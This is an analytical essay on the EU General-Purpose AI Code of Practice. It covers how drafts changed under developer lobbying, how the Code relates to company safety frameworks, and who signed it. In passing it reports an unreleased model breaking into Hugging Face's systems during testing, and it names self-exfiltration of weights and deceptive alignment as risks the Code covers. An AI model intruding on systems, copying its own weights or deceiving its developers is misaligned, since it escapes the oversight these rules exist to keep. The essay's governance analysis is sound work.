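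The duty became narrower in one respect. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have committed developers to obtaining external "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". Under the final text, they need only obtain external model evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do. The company itself judges how likely those abilities are to cause harm.

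Outside evaluators did gain firmer conditions for their work. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The chairs suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators also get access, where appropriate, to a model's internal workings and to a version with few safeguards. After release, developers must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, again unless the model is similarly safe, and must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. A company can normally delay publication of evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. The chairs had suggested 60 days' notice in the December draft.

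Recital 114 of the Act allows internal or external testing, so Microsoft had a legal basis for its objection. The chairs still kept the external testing requirement, even though developers had opposed it for three rounds and political pressure on the Commission was at its greatest in these months. This is the best evidence that developers could not get everything they pressed hard for.

### What the AI Office will hear later, or not at all

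Developers got more of what they wanted on reporting. Microsoft proposed deleting the early assessment of each model and moving the useful parts into the Framework and the Model Report, and the final text roughly matches that proposal. Companies must now estimate in the Framework when they will reach the next level of risk, and describe in the Model Report their plans for developing the model over the following six months.

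The four-week deadline remains, but it now applies to the Framework, which covers a company's models in general. Microsoft was right that an assessment made during training would be incomplete, as any early warning is, but the AI Office has lost a chance to ask questions about a particular model before its developer finishes building it.

The Model Report is still due by the time of release. A developer may send it up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable. A company must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due for release in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe. The final text therefore keeps part of the six-monthly timetable that developers opposed in February.

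Microsoft argued that the Act covers only confirmed incidents, not near misses. Under the final text, a developer does not have to file an incident report if, for example, police stop an attacker who has used its model to plan the sabotage of a power station. If a serious incident happens later, the report on it must include any connected patterns the developer has found, such as data on earlier near misses.

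A near miss such as this failed attack may still require the developer to reassess its Framework or update a Model Report. The developer must send any updated report to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, so the Office may learn of the attack indirectly if the developer decides that its earlier safety argument no longer holds.

### Fundamental rights partly restored

The mandatory list still has four entries: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Microsoft had opposed including manipulation, and Hugging Face objected to all four entries as a set in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft. It considered cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of them and feared that the list would exclude smaller developers and researchers. The chairs kept manipulation despite these objections and defined it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour,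 aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. They note that it could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

Large-scale discrimination did not return to the mandatory list. But the chairs replaced the list of risks for "potential consideration" with a process that every developer must follow. The process starts from five types of risk taken from the Act's definition: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Developers "will draw upon" a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

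The developer of a model that employers use to sort job applications has to consider discrimination when it compiles its first list of possible risks. It then analyses how the harm might arise, and the chairs name "discriminatory bias" as one source to examine. Finally, it decides whether the risk is systemic. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

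Discrimination could easily fail the first of those tests, because older and weaker models discriminate too. The developer may then leave it out, but the Model Report must describe how the developer considered the five types of risk. The AI Office can therefore see how the developer reached its decision and challenge it. Under the March draft, a developer could have left discrimination out with much less explanation.

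This meets part of what the Act's negotiators had demanded in their March letter to Virkkunen. Signatories must now consider risks to rights and democracy, but they do not have to treat them as systemic. In a more detailed joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations had objected that the March draft used fundamental rights only as background information. They also objected that it did not tell developers where to start looking, as the final text now does.

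The organisations also warned in the letter that external assessors would examine only the risks that developers had identified. This is still the case under the final text, so a company that has ruled out discrimination as a risk does not have to let anyone test for it before release.

Civil society groups and legislators had asked for something like the new process, and no developer is known to have done so. If van der Geest is right about what officials told civil society groups in the spring, the critics got more than they had been led to expect.

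The chairs may not have had the power to grant some of what they wanted. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) blame the Act, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. They see no clear reason why large-scale discrimination, manipulation or false output should count as a systemic risk only when it comes from such a model. If many employers and lenders rely on the same biased model, its errors can distort decisions across whole sectors, however advanced the model is. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and lists negative effects on fundamental rights as a systemic risk in its own right.

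The Act's definition left the chairs some discretion, since they kept manipulation on the mandatory list despite the same difficulty. But their joint statement shows that they mostly shared the narrow reading. They call the link to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of the definition and ask the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. This makes it less likely that Google and Microsoft persuaded the chairs to adopt an interpretation they would otherwise have rejected.

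### Copyright moved both ways

The final copyright chapter keeps the third draft's general approach, but several changes matter to companies and rights holders. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* calls the chapter consistent with the third draft.

The biggest change was to drop the check on datasets obtained from others, which reduced the copyright measures from six in the third draft to five in the final chapter. Microsoft had asked the chairs to delete the check in February. Before dropping it, the chairs had reduced it to a question about robots.txt. The April paper does not mention the check. Signatories now have no specific duty under the Code to ask where a ready-made dataset came from. This widened the gap that Open Future had noticed for companies that download collections of pirated books.

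Elsewhere, the chairs made the rules stricter. Developers must exclude recognised piracy sites from crawling, where the March draft required only reasonable efforts to do so. A duty to make reasonable efforts against memorisation became a duty to put proportionate technical safeguards in place to prevent a model from reproducing protected works unlawfully. Both changes went against developers, who had wanted "reasonable efforts" as the general standard.

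The chairs also restored a statement that Microsoft had wanted removed. In Zacherl's copy, signatories acknowledge that EU copyright law "is based on prior consent save where an exception or limitation applies". The third draft had dropped a similar sentence. The acknowledgement creates no new duty, but rights holders can again quote it against signatories.

The final copyright chapter does not meet the objection that the German book trade association, the Börsenverein (2025), raised in March. The association thought the third draft settled open legal questions at authors' expense. It wanted a code strict enough that companies following it would not break copyright law and expose themselves to private lawsuits. Under the final text, following the Code "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law, and companies remain responsible for checking their policies against national rules. Rights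 holders keep their freedom to sue, but authors must go to court to enforce what they had hoped the Code would require.

### Whistleblowers, security and the decision to release

Some changes in the last round have no counterpart in Microsoft's April paper. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who give the AI Office information about systemic risks. The final text instead lists non-retaliation as one example of what a "healthy risk culture" may look like. The example also covers people who publish such information, but signatories no longer promise outright to follow it. EU whistleblower law still applies, though in their statement the chairs call current protections limited and recommend a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

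The final text also dropped the explicit security standard. The March draft required developers to meet at least RAND's SL3 level "or equivalent" and, in some cases, higher levels. Now each company sets its own "Security Goal", which must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who are not working for a state. The chairs describe those outsiders as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. SL3 was aimed at much the same kind of attacker, so the minimum may have changed little. The final text no longer names the higher levels, and a company can replace most of the listed precautions with others that achieve the same purpose. Microsoft had asked for that kind of flexibility in February.

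The final text made the commitment on whether to release a model firmer. In the third draft, a comparison of the model's risks with the developer's own criteria would "inform" the decision. Developers "will only proceed" under the final text if they have found the risks acceptable, and otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back. They still write the criteria, but must justify them to the AI Office and include a safety margin.

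The Safety and Security chapter went from 16 commitments to ten, mostly through mergers. Microsoft had asked for overlapping commitments to be combined, but ordinary editing could also explain the change. Overall, developers gained most on the timing of reports and on detailed instructions, and least on outside testing and on which dangers they must always examine.

### First verdicts

Paul, Weiss thought the simplified text left developers unsure what would satisfy the AI Office, because the chairs had "stripped back" the detail on what a Framework should contain and relied more on general principles. Microsoft had asked for a less prescriptive code, and this uncertainty was a result of making it less prescriptive. Developers expressed their views of the final text mainly by signing or refusing to sign.

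ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), written after the new duties began to apply, describes the Code as "the default and straightforward means" of showing compliance. In the first drafting round, ALLAI had asked for seven more risks on the mandatory list.

The chairs wrote that the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", without saying which provisions they meant, but they called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They had written it on the assumption that only five to 15 companies would have to follow it, and said they had repeatedly told the AI Office so. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years if it stayed the same. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for developers to contest their classification. They also asked it to review the chapter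 regularly, for instance every two years, and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

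## Which ideas in the final text came from developers' own safety frameworks

The final Safety and Security chapter does not name any company's safety framework as a source. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which gives the full text, refers only to "international approaches" in general and, by title, to a RAND report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The case that the chairs borrowed from developers therefore depends on how closely the texts match and which came first. It is strong for the chapter's basic design but weak for several of its most demanding duties.

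### What existed when the chairs began

The idea of a developer safety framework came from outside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with first proposing "Responsible Scaling Policies". Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

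Under its original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the model rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind set "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the first version of its framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the second also covered deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

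At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, to assign responsibility for this work internally, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks.

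These documents have since changed a great deal. The table relies on the changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the version list in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*.

| Company | Versions in force during the drafting | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025), 2.2 (May 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Original (December 2023), version 2 (April 2025) | Version 2, which OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026 |
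| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced the rewrite of its safety framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing and another, Astra, approached the framework's highest level for cyber capability.

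The chapter's basic design was already in place in the chairs' first draft, in November 2024. Most of the twelve company frameworks listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's, came out around the Paris summit in February 2025, too late to have shaped that design. But the draft's idea of a level at which a risk is intolerable without safeguards is very close to the commitments the companies had already signed in Seoul.

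Five of the six entries on the first risk list also had a counterpart in OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's framework. The exception, large-scale discrimination, was the only one of the six that the chairs later moved off the mandatory list altogether. Every risk on the final list was therefore one that a leading developer had at some point chosen to track. This doesn't show that the chairs were copying, since the legal argument about high-impact capabilities also counted against discrimination.

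### The Framework

The chapter's first commitment is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework. The framework must describe when the developer will test its models, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it would need at each risk tier and who is responsible. It must also describe whether and how outside bodies, including governments, influence the decision to proceed. All these requirements have precedents in company frameworks or the Seoul commitments, and the one on outside bodies closely follows the Seoul text.

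The main difference is what signatories must do after writing the document. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. In their yearly review, they must record any failures to follow their own Framework, with the reasons, and plan how to correct them. Every update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

The changelog addresses a known weakness of company frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was reasonably adapting a commitment or backing away from it.

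### Tiers, and the decision to go ahead

For each of the four risks on the mandatory list, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after allowing a safety margin for testing errors and safeguards that fail.

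Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's ratings and Google DeepMind's critical levels are clear precedents for the tiers. The decision rule also has a precedent in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. As of May 2025, the policy let the company deploy a model that was far enough below the next threshold, or one that had crossed it if the required safeguards were in place.

The Code covers more than the developers' own frameworks. Signatories need a formal threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic did not have during the drafting. The Code also calls for a judgement about overall risk, whereas the company frameworks mostly treated each danger separately. Developers still set the thresholds, as they did in the voluntary frameworks.

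### A worked example: cyberattacks

The table sets version 2 of OpenAI's framework beside the Code, for a model that might help attackers break into computer systems.

| Step | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | OpenAI decides what to track, and chose cybersecurity | Every signatory must assess cyber offence |
| Setting the threshold | "Critical" means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance | The developer writes its own measurable tiers, including one its model has not reached |
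| Reaching it | OpenAI must "sufficiently" minimise the risk during development, as well as before release | The developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Checking the decision | An internal Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leaders | Outsiders test the model, with exceptions, and the AI Office receives a detailed justification |
| Changing the rule | OpenAI can rewrite it | The developer can rewrite it, but must explain the change to the AI Office |

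OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a lower threshold, "High", at which safeguards must be adequate before release but not during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the standard for these safeguards "super vague", because one would want risks sufficiently reduced at any level of danger. The Code's word "acceptable" has the same problem, but the Code adds a duty to give the AI Office reasons, including the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

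OpenAI's later document for regulators takes a category of harm from the Code and divides it into tiers that OpenAI set itself. Its definition of cyber offence repeats the Code's almost word for word, including the examples of automated vulnerability discovery and attack scaling. The second tier describes a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, much like the company's existing High threshold, and the third matches its Critical threshold.

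In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold. This creates a problem under the Code but not under OpenAI's own framework. Astra's abilities correspond to the third tier, and the document published in May has no fourth. The Code requires a signatory to have a tier that its model has not reached, so that the scale does not run out as models become most dangerous. OpenAI would therefore need to define a higher tier before using these tiers to justify releasing Astra in the EU.

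### Safeguards and the security of model weights

The Code requires a signatory to describe, at a high level, the safeguards it would need at each tier. The closest precedent is Anthropic's policy, which set out two packages of measures, the ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards, and linked the second to particular capabilities. Here the Code requires less detail than the strictest company framework already contained. It lists examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data or restricting access to vetted users, but the developer chooses among them.

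Anthropic also allowed itself an interim period. If a model needed the stronger safeguards and the company could not apply them at once, it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until the safeguards were ready. The Code has no separate rule for this situation. Whatever measures the developer uses, the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable before proceeding.

Companies had usually tied stronger protection for model weights to more dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind did so using RAND's scale of security levels, which the chairs' earlier drafts also used. The final Code instead sets one minimum level of security for every signatory, covering insiders and non-state attackers, although a company may phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. In May 2025, Anthropic had left sophisticated insiders out of its ASL-3 security standard, whereas the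 Code's definition of insider threats expressly includes senior managers, researchers and the model itself.

The Code exempts developers from having to secure a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief would gain little from such a model. But it also means that one company can reduce its competitors' security duties by releasing a powerful open model.

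### Model Reports and system cards

Model Reports contain much of the same information as the system cards that several developers were already publishing. Anthropic's internal practice was a closer precedent for their purpose. Its policy required staff to write up a model's capabilities and safeguards for the executives who would decide on its release, and the Code's report must explain why the company thinks it can go ahead.

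The chairs also drew on a newer kind of company document, the specification of model behavior. A Model Report must include or link to a specification of how the model should behave, which instructions take priority and which topics it should refuse to discuss. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since 2024.

A company can decide what goes into a system card, but the Code sets a minimum content for a Model Report. The report must include all the evaluation results needed to understand the systemic risks, details of how the company ran the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. An official who reads the samples has some chance of noticing a badly designed test or a model that refused to do the tasks, which a summary score can hide.

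The public may not benefit from these reports. The AI Office gets the full version, with redactions only where national security law requires them, but signatories publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI says it will keep publishing details in system cards, but the Code does not require it to publish anything as detailed as its existing cards.

### Lighter duties for similar models

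The rule for "similarly safe or safer" models, which exempts some releases from external evaluation and other duties, also resembles company practice. The versions of Anthropic's policy in force during the drafting required a comprehensive assessment only when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed that way. One measure of greater capability was a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in training methods.

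The Code's comparison does not use computing power, which is probably an improvement because developers can now make models much more capable without much more training. If the older model no longer qualifies as safe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

The weakness is that a model released before the Code can serve as the reference, so the safety standard for the first models under the new rules could depend on a judgement that a company made under its own voluntary framework.

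### What came from elsewhere

The chairs went furthest beyond company practice in the parts of the chapter that limit a developer's discretion. External evaluation is the clearest example, and developers lobbied against it throughout. Companies used outside testers, but usually invited them and set the terms. The G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, agreed in 2023, had already recommended independent external testing, so the idea had some international support before the chairs made it a default.

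OpenAI's 2026 framework still describes outside testing as something the company "may" seek. The framework is a public summary of a fuller document, so this wording doesn't prove that OpenAI tests less than the Code requires, but it is a weaker promise than the one OpenAI made by signing. OpenAI's practice has since changed. In November 2026, the company announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The pilot includes a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

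Incident reporting came from Article 55 of the Act, which requires it. Most of the Code's deadlines match those that Article 73 sets for high-risk AI systems: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The chairs added a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. A final report, due within 60 days of resolution, must analyse the incident's root cause.

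The Code's rules on responsibility inside the company come from an older practice in banks and other heavily regulated businesses, which separate the managers who take risks from those who monitor them and have auditors check both. A company can comply, for example, by having a board committee oversee systemic risk, making the heads of research or product responsible for managing it, and appointing another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, to monitor them. An internal auditor or someone in a similar position then reports to the board on whether the system works.

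Developers had little of this in their own frameworks. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy, and the Seoul signatories promised in general terms to assign responsibilities. But Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. OpenAI's 2026 framework assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary, but does not specify which executive monitors risk independently of the people building the products.

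OpenAI tracked persuasion in its 2023 framework, and the chairs put harmful manipulation on their first list. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The chairs still kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list three months later, which suggests they were not simply following the leading companies.

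### Did companies write their own duties?

One reading of these facts is that the Code lets companies define what the law requires of them. They invented most of the structure, and each still writes its own tiers, chooses its safeguards and decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code's glossary gives this reading some support, since it defines "best practice" as whatever developers of models with systemic risk accept as best.

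On the second reading, the chairs took promises that companies could drop at will and put them under a regulator's supervision. They also followed Article 56 of the Act, which requires drafters of codes to take account of international approaches. The Seoul commitments were the most obvious such approach for frontier models, and the EU had taken part in the summit. Starting from scratch would have meant ignoring most of the existing practical experience.

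Developers have their own reasons for stressing continuity between the Code and their earlier safety work. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (July 2025) says that signing the Code reinforces safety measures "we have pioneered". OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says that the company contributed to the Code and that the Code builds on work it had advanced, such as its system cards, its network of outside testers and its Model Spec. It also presents the Frontier Governance Framework as building on the Preparedness Framework.

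This account is accurate about the shared design, but it is also a company's description of its own good record, published two days before the Commission's power to fine began. It does not mention manipulation, an area where OpenAI had moved away from what the Code requires. GovAI makes a similar claim for the whole industry, calling company frameworks a foundation for regulation, including the AI Act. That is true of the Code but less true of the Act, because Anthropic's was the only one of the three policies that existed when negotiators reached their deal in December 2023.

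If the chairs had merely copied company practice into the Code, they would have set a low standard. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores depend on SaferAI's own idea of good risk management, and they measure what companies have written down, not what they do. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) reached a harsher verdict on OpenAI's policy in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They classified what the policy requires, encourages, allows and rules out, and concluded that it guarantees no risk-mitigation practices.

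The Code addresses several of the gaps that SaferAI found. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified risks, and the Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It also requires a company's Framework to be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If the AI Office applied the glossary's definition, it could ask companies for something closer to that standard than to what most had promised.

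The Code doesn't define how much risk a company may tolerate, which is probably the most important gap it leaves open. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining this themselves. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that companies choose their own level, but argues that setting the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The protection is weaker than CSET suggests, because a signatory can update its Framework at any time, as long as it records the change, gives its reasons and tells the AI Office.

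A company's freedom to rewrite its voluntary policy now matters less than it did. Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy voluntary, and the company replaced much of it in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is organised around recommendations to the industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and covers its once-central safety levels in an appendix. As a signatory to the Code, however, Anthropic must still give the AI Office measurable tiers for all four mandatory risks. The Code therefore preserves part of a design that Anthropic, the first company to adopt it, has since moved away from.

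Companies have also started to take up ideas from the Code. In August 2025, METR, which had proposed the original concept, published a model framework that it describes as drawing mainly on the Code and secondarily on company policies (METR, 2025). The following month, Google DeepMind (2025) said that its assessments included systematic risk identification, analysis of capabilities and "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", the same three steps as in the Code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities". According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the same version adopted a security standard covering insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The Code's minimum covers much the same attackers.

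The second reading therefore fits most of the chapter better, though the first is right about the level of acceptable risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some of them into law. Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups, so he is not a neutral judge of its value, but this description is accurate.

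Manipulation is the best test of which reading will hold in practice. The Code requires measurable tiers for it. OpenAI's public framework has none. In it, OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more than it has published. If it hasn't, the Office has to decide whether a signatory can meet the requirement by explaining that it does not yet know how to set such tiers.

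## Who signed, why Meta refused, and what has followed up to December 2026

Most of the large developers that had fought over the Code's wording signed it. Within days of its publication, OpenAI announced that it would sign. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, indicated that his company would probably sign, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Google and Anthropic had not stated a position when Meta refused on 18 July 2025. Both signed before the new duties began to apply on 2 August, as did Mistral AI, which had just joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act.

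Google signed, but on 30 July its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. He was worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Google had already raised copyright and trade secrets in the paper it sent to German ministries in February. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

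The table shows who had signed as of September 2026, based on the official list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The last row names only some of the companies missing from that list.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code (21) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
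| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Apple, Hugging Face, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |

The number of signatories seems to have fallen. In February 2026 the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29. The Commission does not explain the difference on its page and warns only that new signatures may take time to appear. The total matters less than it seems, because the chairs expected the Safety and Security chapter to cover only five to 15 companies, and most of the obvious candidates outside China have signed it.

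Some companies with access to the drafters did not sign the Code. The reported invitation list for the provider workshops included eight well-known US companies. Five of them signed the whole Code, while Meta, Apple and Hugging Face did not.

xAI's choice is surprising if the safety rules were the most burdensome part of the Code. It accepted the longest chapter, which applies to the fewest companies, and turned down the two that apply to everyone. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The European Commission says that a company which opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of signing for that chapter only.

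### Meta's two objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, warned in February 2025 that the company would not sign the Code as it then stood. On 18 July, eight days after the final text came out, he wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his two reasons: the Code created legal uncertainties for developers, and it contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also thought it would slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies.

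Kaplan did not say which provisions he meant. His verdict had hardly changed since February, although the chairs had since dropped the numerical targets, moved discrimination off the mandatory risk list and removed the check on third-party datasets. Either these concessions did not address Meta's concerns, or the company had reasons for refusing that no likely revision would have resolved.

His point about uncertainty has some force. A signatory can follow the Code and still breach the Act, and the Code leaves important terms open, such as how much risk is "acceptable". The Commission later gave the complaint some support. In October 2026, when companies had been working with Commitment 8 for 15 months, it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of that commitment alone. Commitment 8 requires a company to decide who inside it oversees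 systemic risk, who manages it, who monitors it and who checks that the system works. The analysis covers how companies should interpret the commitment, concentrates on this division of roles "because the need for clarification is greatest here", and ends with a detailed checklist.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the Act, however, so refusing to sign does not remove it. A company that does not sign has to persuade the AI Office that its own measures are good enough, without an agreed standard to point to. On the day of Kaplan's post, the Commission published guidelines on the Act's key concepts, which help both signatories and non-signatories.

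Signing carries a legal risk, because rights holders can quote the Copyright chapter's statement on prior consent against signatories. Authors were already suing Meta in the United States over its use of pirated books to train its Llama models. But this risk can be at most part of the reason Meta refused, because Anthropic faced a similar lawsuit and signed.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

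Kaplan's other objection is easier to test, at least for the provisions that developers had disputed most.

| Subject | What the Act says | What the Code adds | Beyond the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders | Testing may be internal or external, as appropriate | External evaluation before release, with two exemptions | Yes |
| Responsibility inside the company | Nothing specific | Four defined roles, with resources for each | Yes, in its detail |
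| Copyright | A policy for complying with copyright law and respecting opt-outs | Excluding recognised piracy sites, safeguards against infringing output, a way to complain | Partly |
| Security | "Adequate" protection for the model and its hardware | Protection against insiders and non-state attackers at least | No, it gives a meaning to "adequate" |
| Serious incidents | Report them without undue delay | Deadlines of two to 15 days | No, it gives a meaning to "undue delay" |

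External evaluation is Meta's best example. The copyright measures are harder to classify. The rule on known piracy sites is a reasonable reading of Article 53, because a policy for obeying copyright law would be inadequate if it let a company's crawlers collect from those sites. The complaints procedure has less basis in the text.

"Far beyond" is an exaggeration for the Code as a whole. The Act left it to codes of practice to specify how developers should meet its general duties, and most of the disputed measures do that. A developer can also decline the Code and argue that good internal testing satisfies Article 55, although in practice the gap analysis the Commission suggests for non-signatories narrows that freedom.

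### Open weights

Meta had another reason to dislike the Safety and Security chapter. In 2025 it was the most prominent US company that let anyone download the weights of its main models. Under the Code, safeguards must hold up against people who try to defeat them. This is much harder for an open model, because someone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer may therefore have to show that the model would be acceptably safe without those safeguards.

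The difficulty again comes mainly from the Act, whose open-source exemption excludes models with systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The chairs also made some allowances for open-source models. Samwald and colleagues end the duty to secure a model's weights once the developer has published them. In the Copyright chapter, a developer of an open-source model need only warn users in the documentation against infringing uses, while other developers must prohibit such uses in their terms.

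Open weights also explain why Meta refused to sign in 2025 better than they explain why it still has not signed. The first model in its Muse Spark series, released in April 2026, was closed. In September Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about version 1.3. In October it released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, without saying whether the weights would follow. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's obligations under the Act depend on whether it publishes the weights. That overstates the difference for a frontier model, which the exemption would not cover even if its weights were open. If Muse Wonder stays closed, Meta will face much the same practical problems under the chapter as Google and OpenAI, which signed it.

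The Commission holds that signing the Code is voluntary, but that companies that refuse, like Meta, must still comply with the AI Act. The Code has no signing deadline, so Meta could still join.

### What the refusal shows about influence

Meta's refusal to sign is an obvious objection to the claim that large developers got the Code they wanted. The final text kept external evaluation and the mandatory assessment of manipulation, both of which companies had opposed. Microsoft and Google signed, but they had criticised the text until late in the drafting.

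Nemitz and Oueslati, however, argued in June 2025 that companies could weaken the Code by threatening not to sign it. Meta and Google both cast doubt on their participation in February, and the March draft contained several concessions. On this view, the threat had already weakened the Code by July, and the companies that signed benefited from the softer text whether or not Meta joined them.

The order of events is consistent with this for only some of the changes. In December, before anyone publicly threatened to stay out of the Code, the chairs had already softened the rules on external evaluation and the deadline for Model Reports. They made several copyright rules stricter in the last round, while Meta was still threatening to stay out. Kaplan's public warning also didn't include any provision that could be matched to a change, whereas Google and Microsoft requested specific amendments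 in writing.

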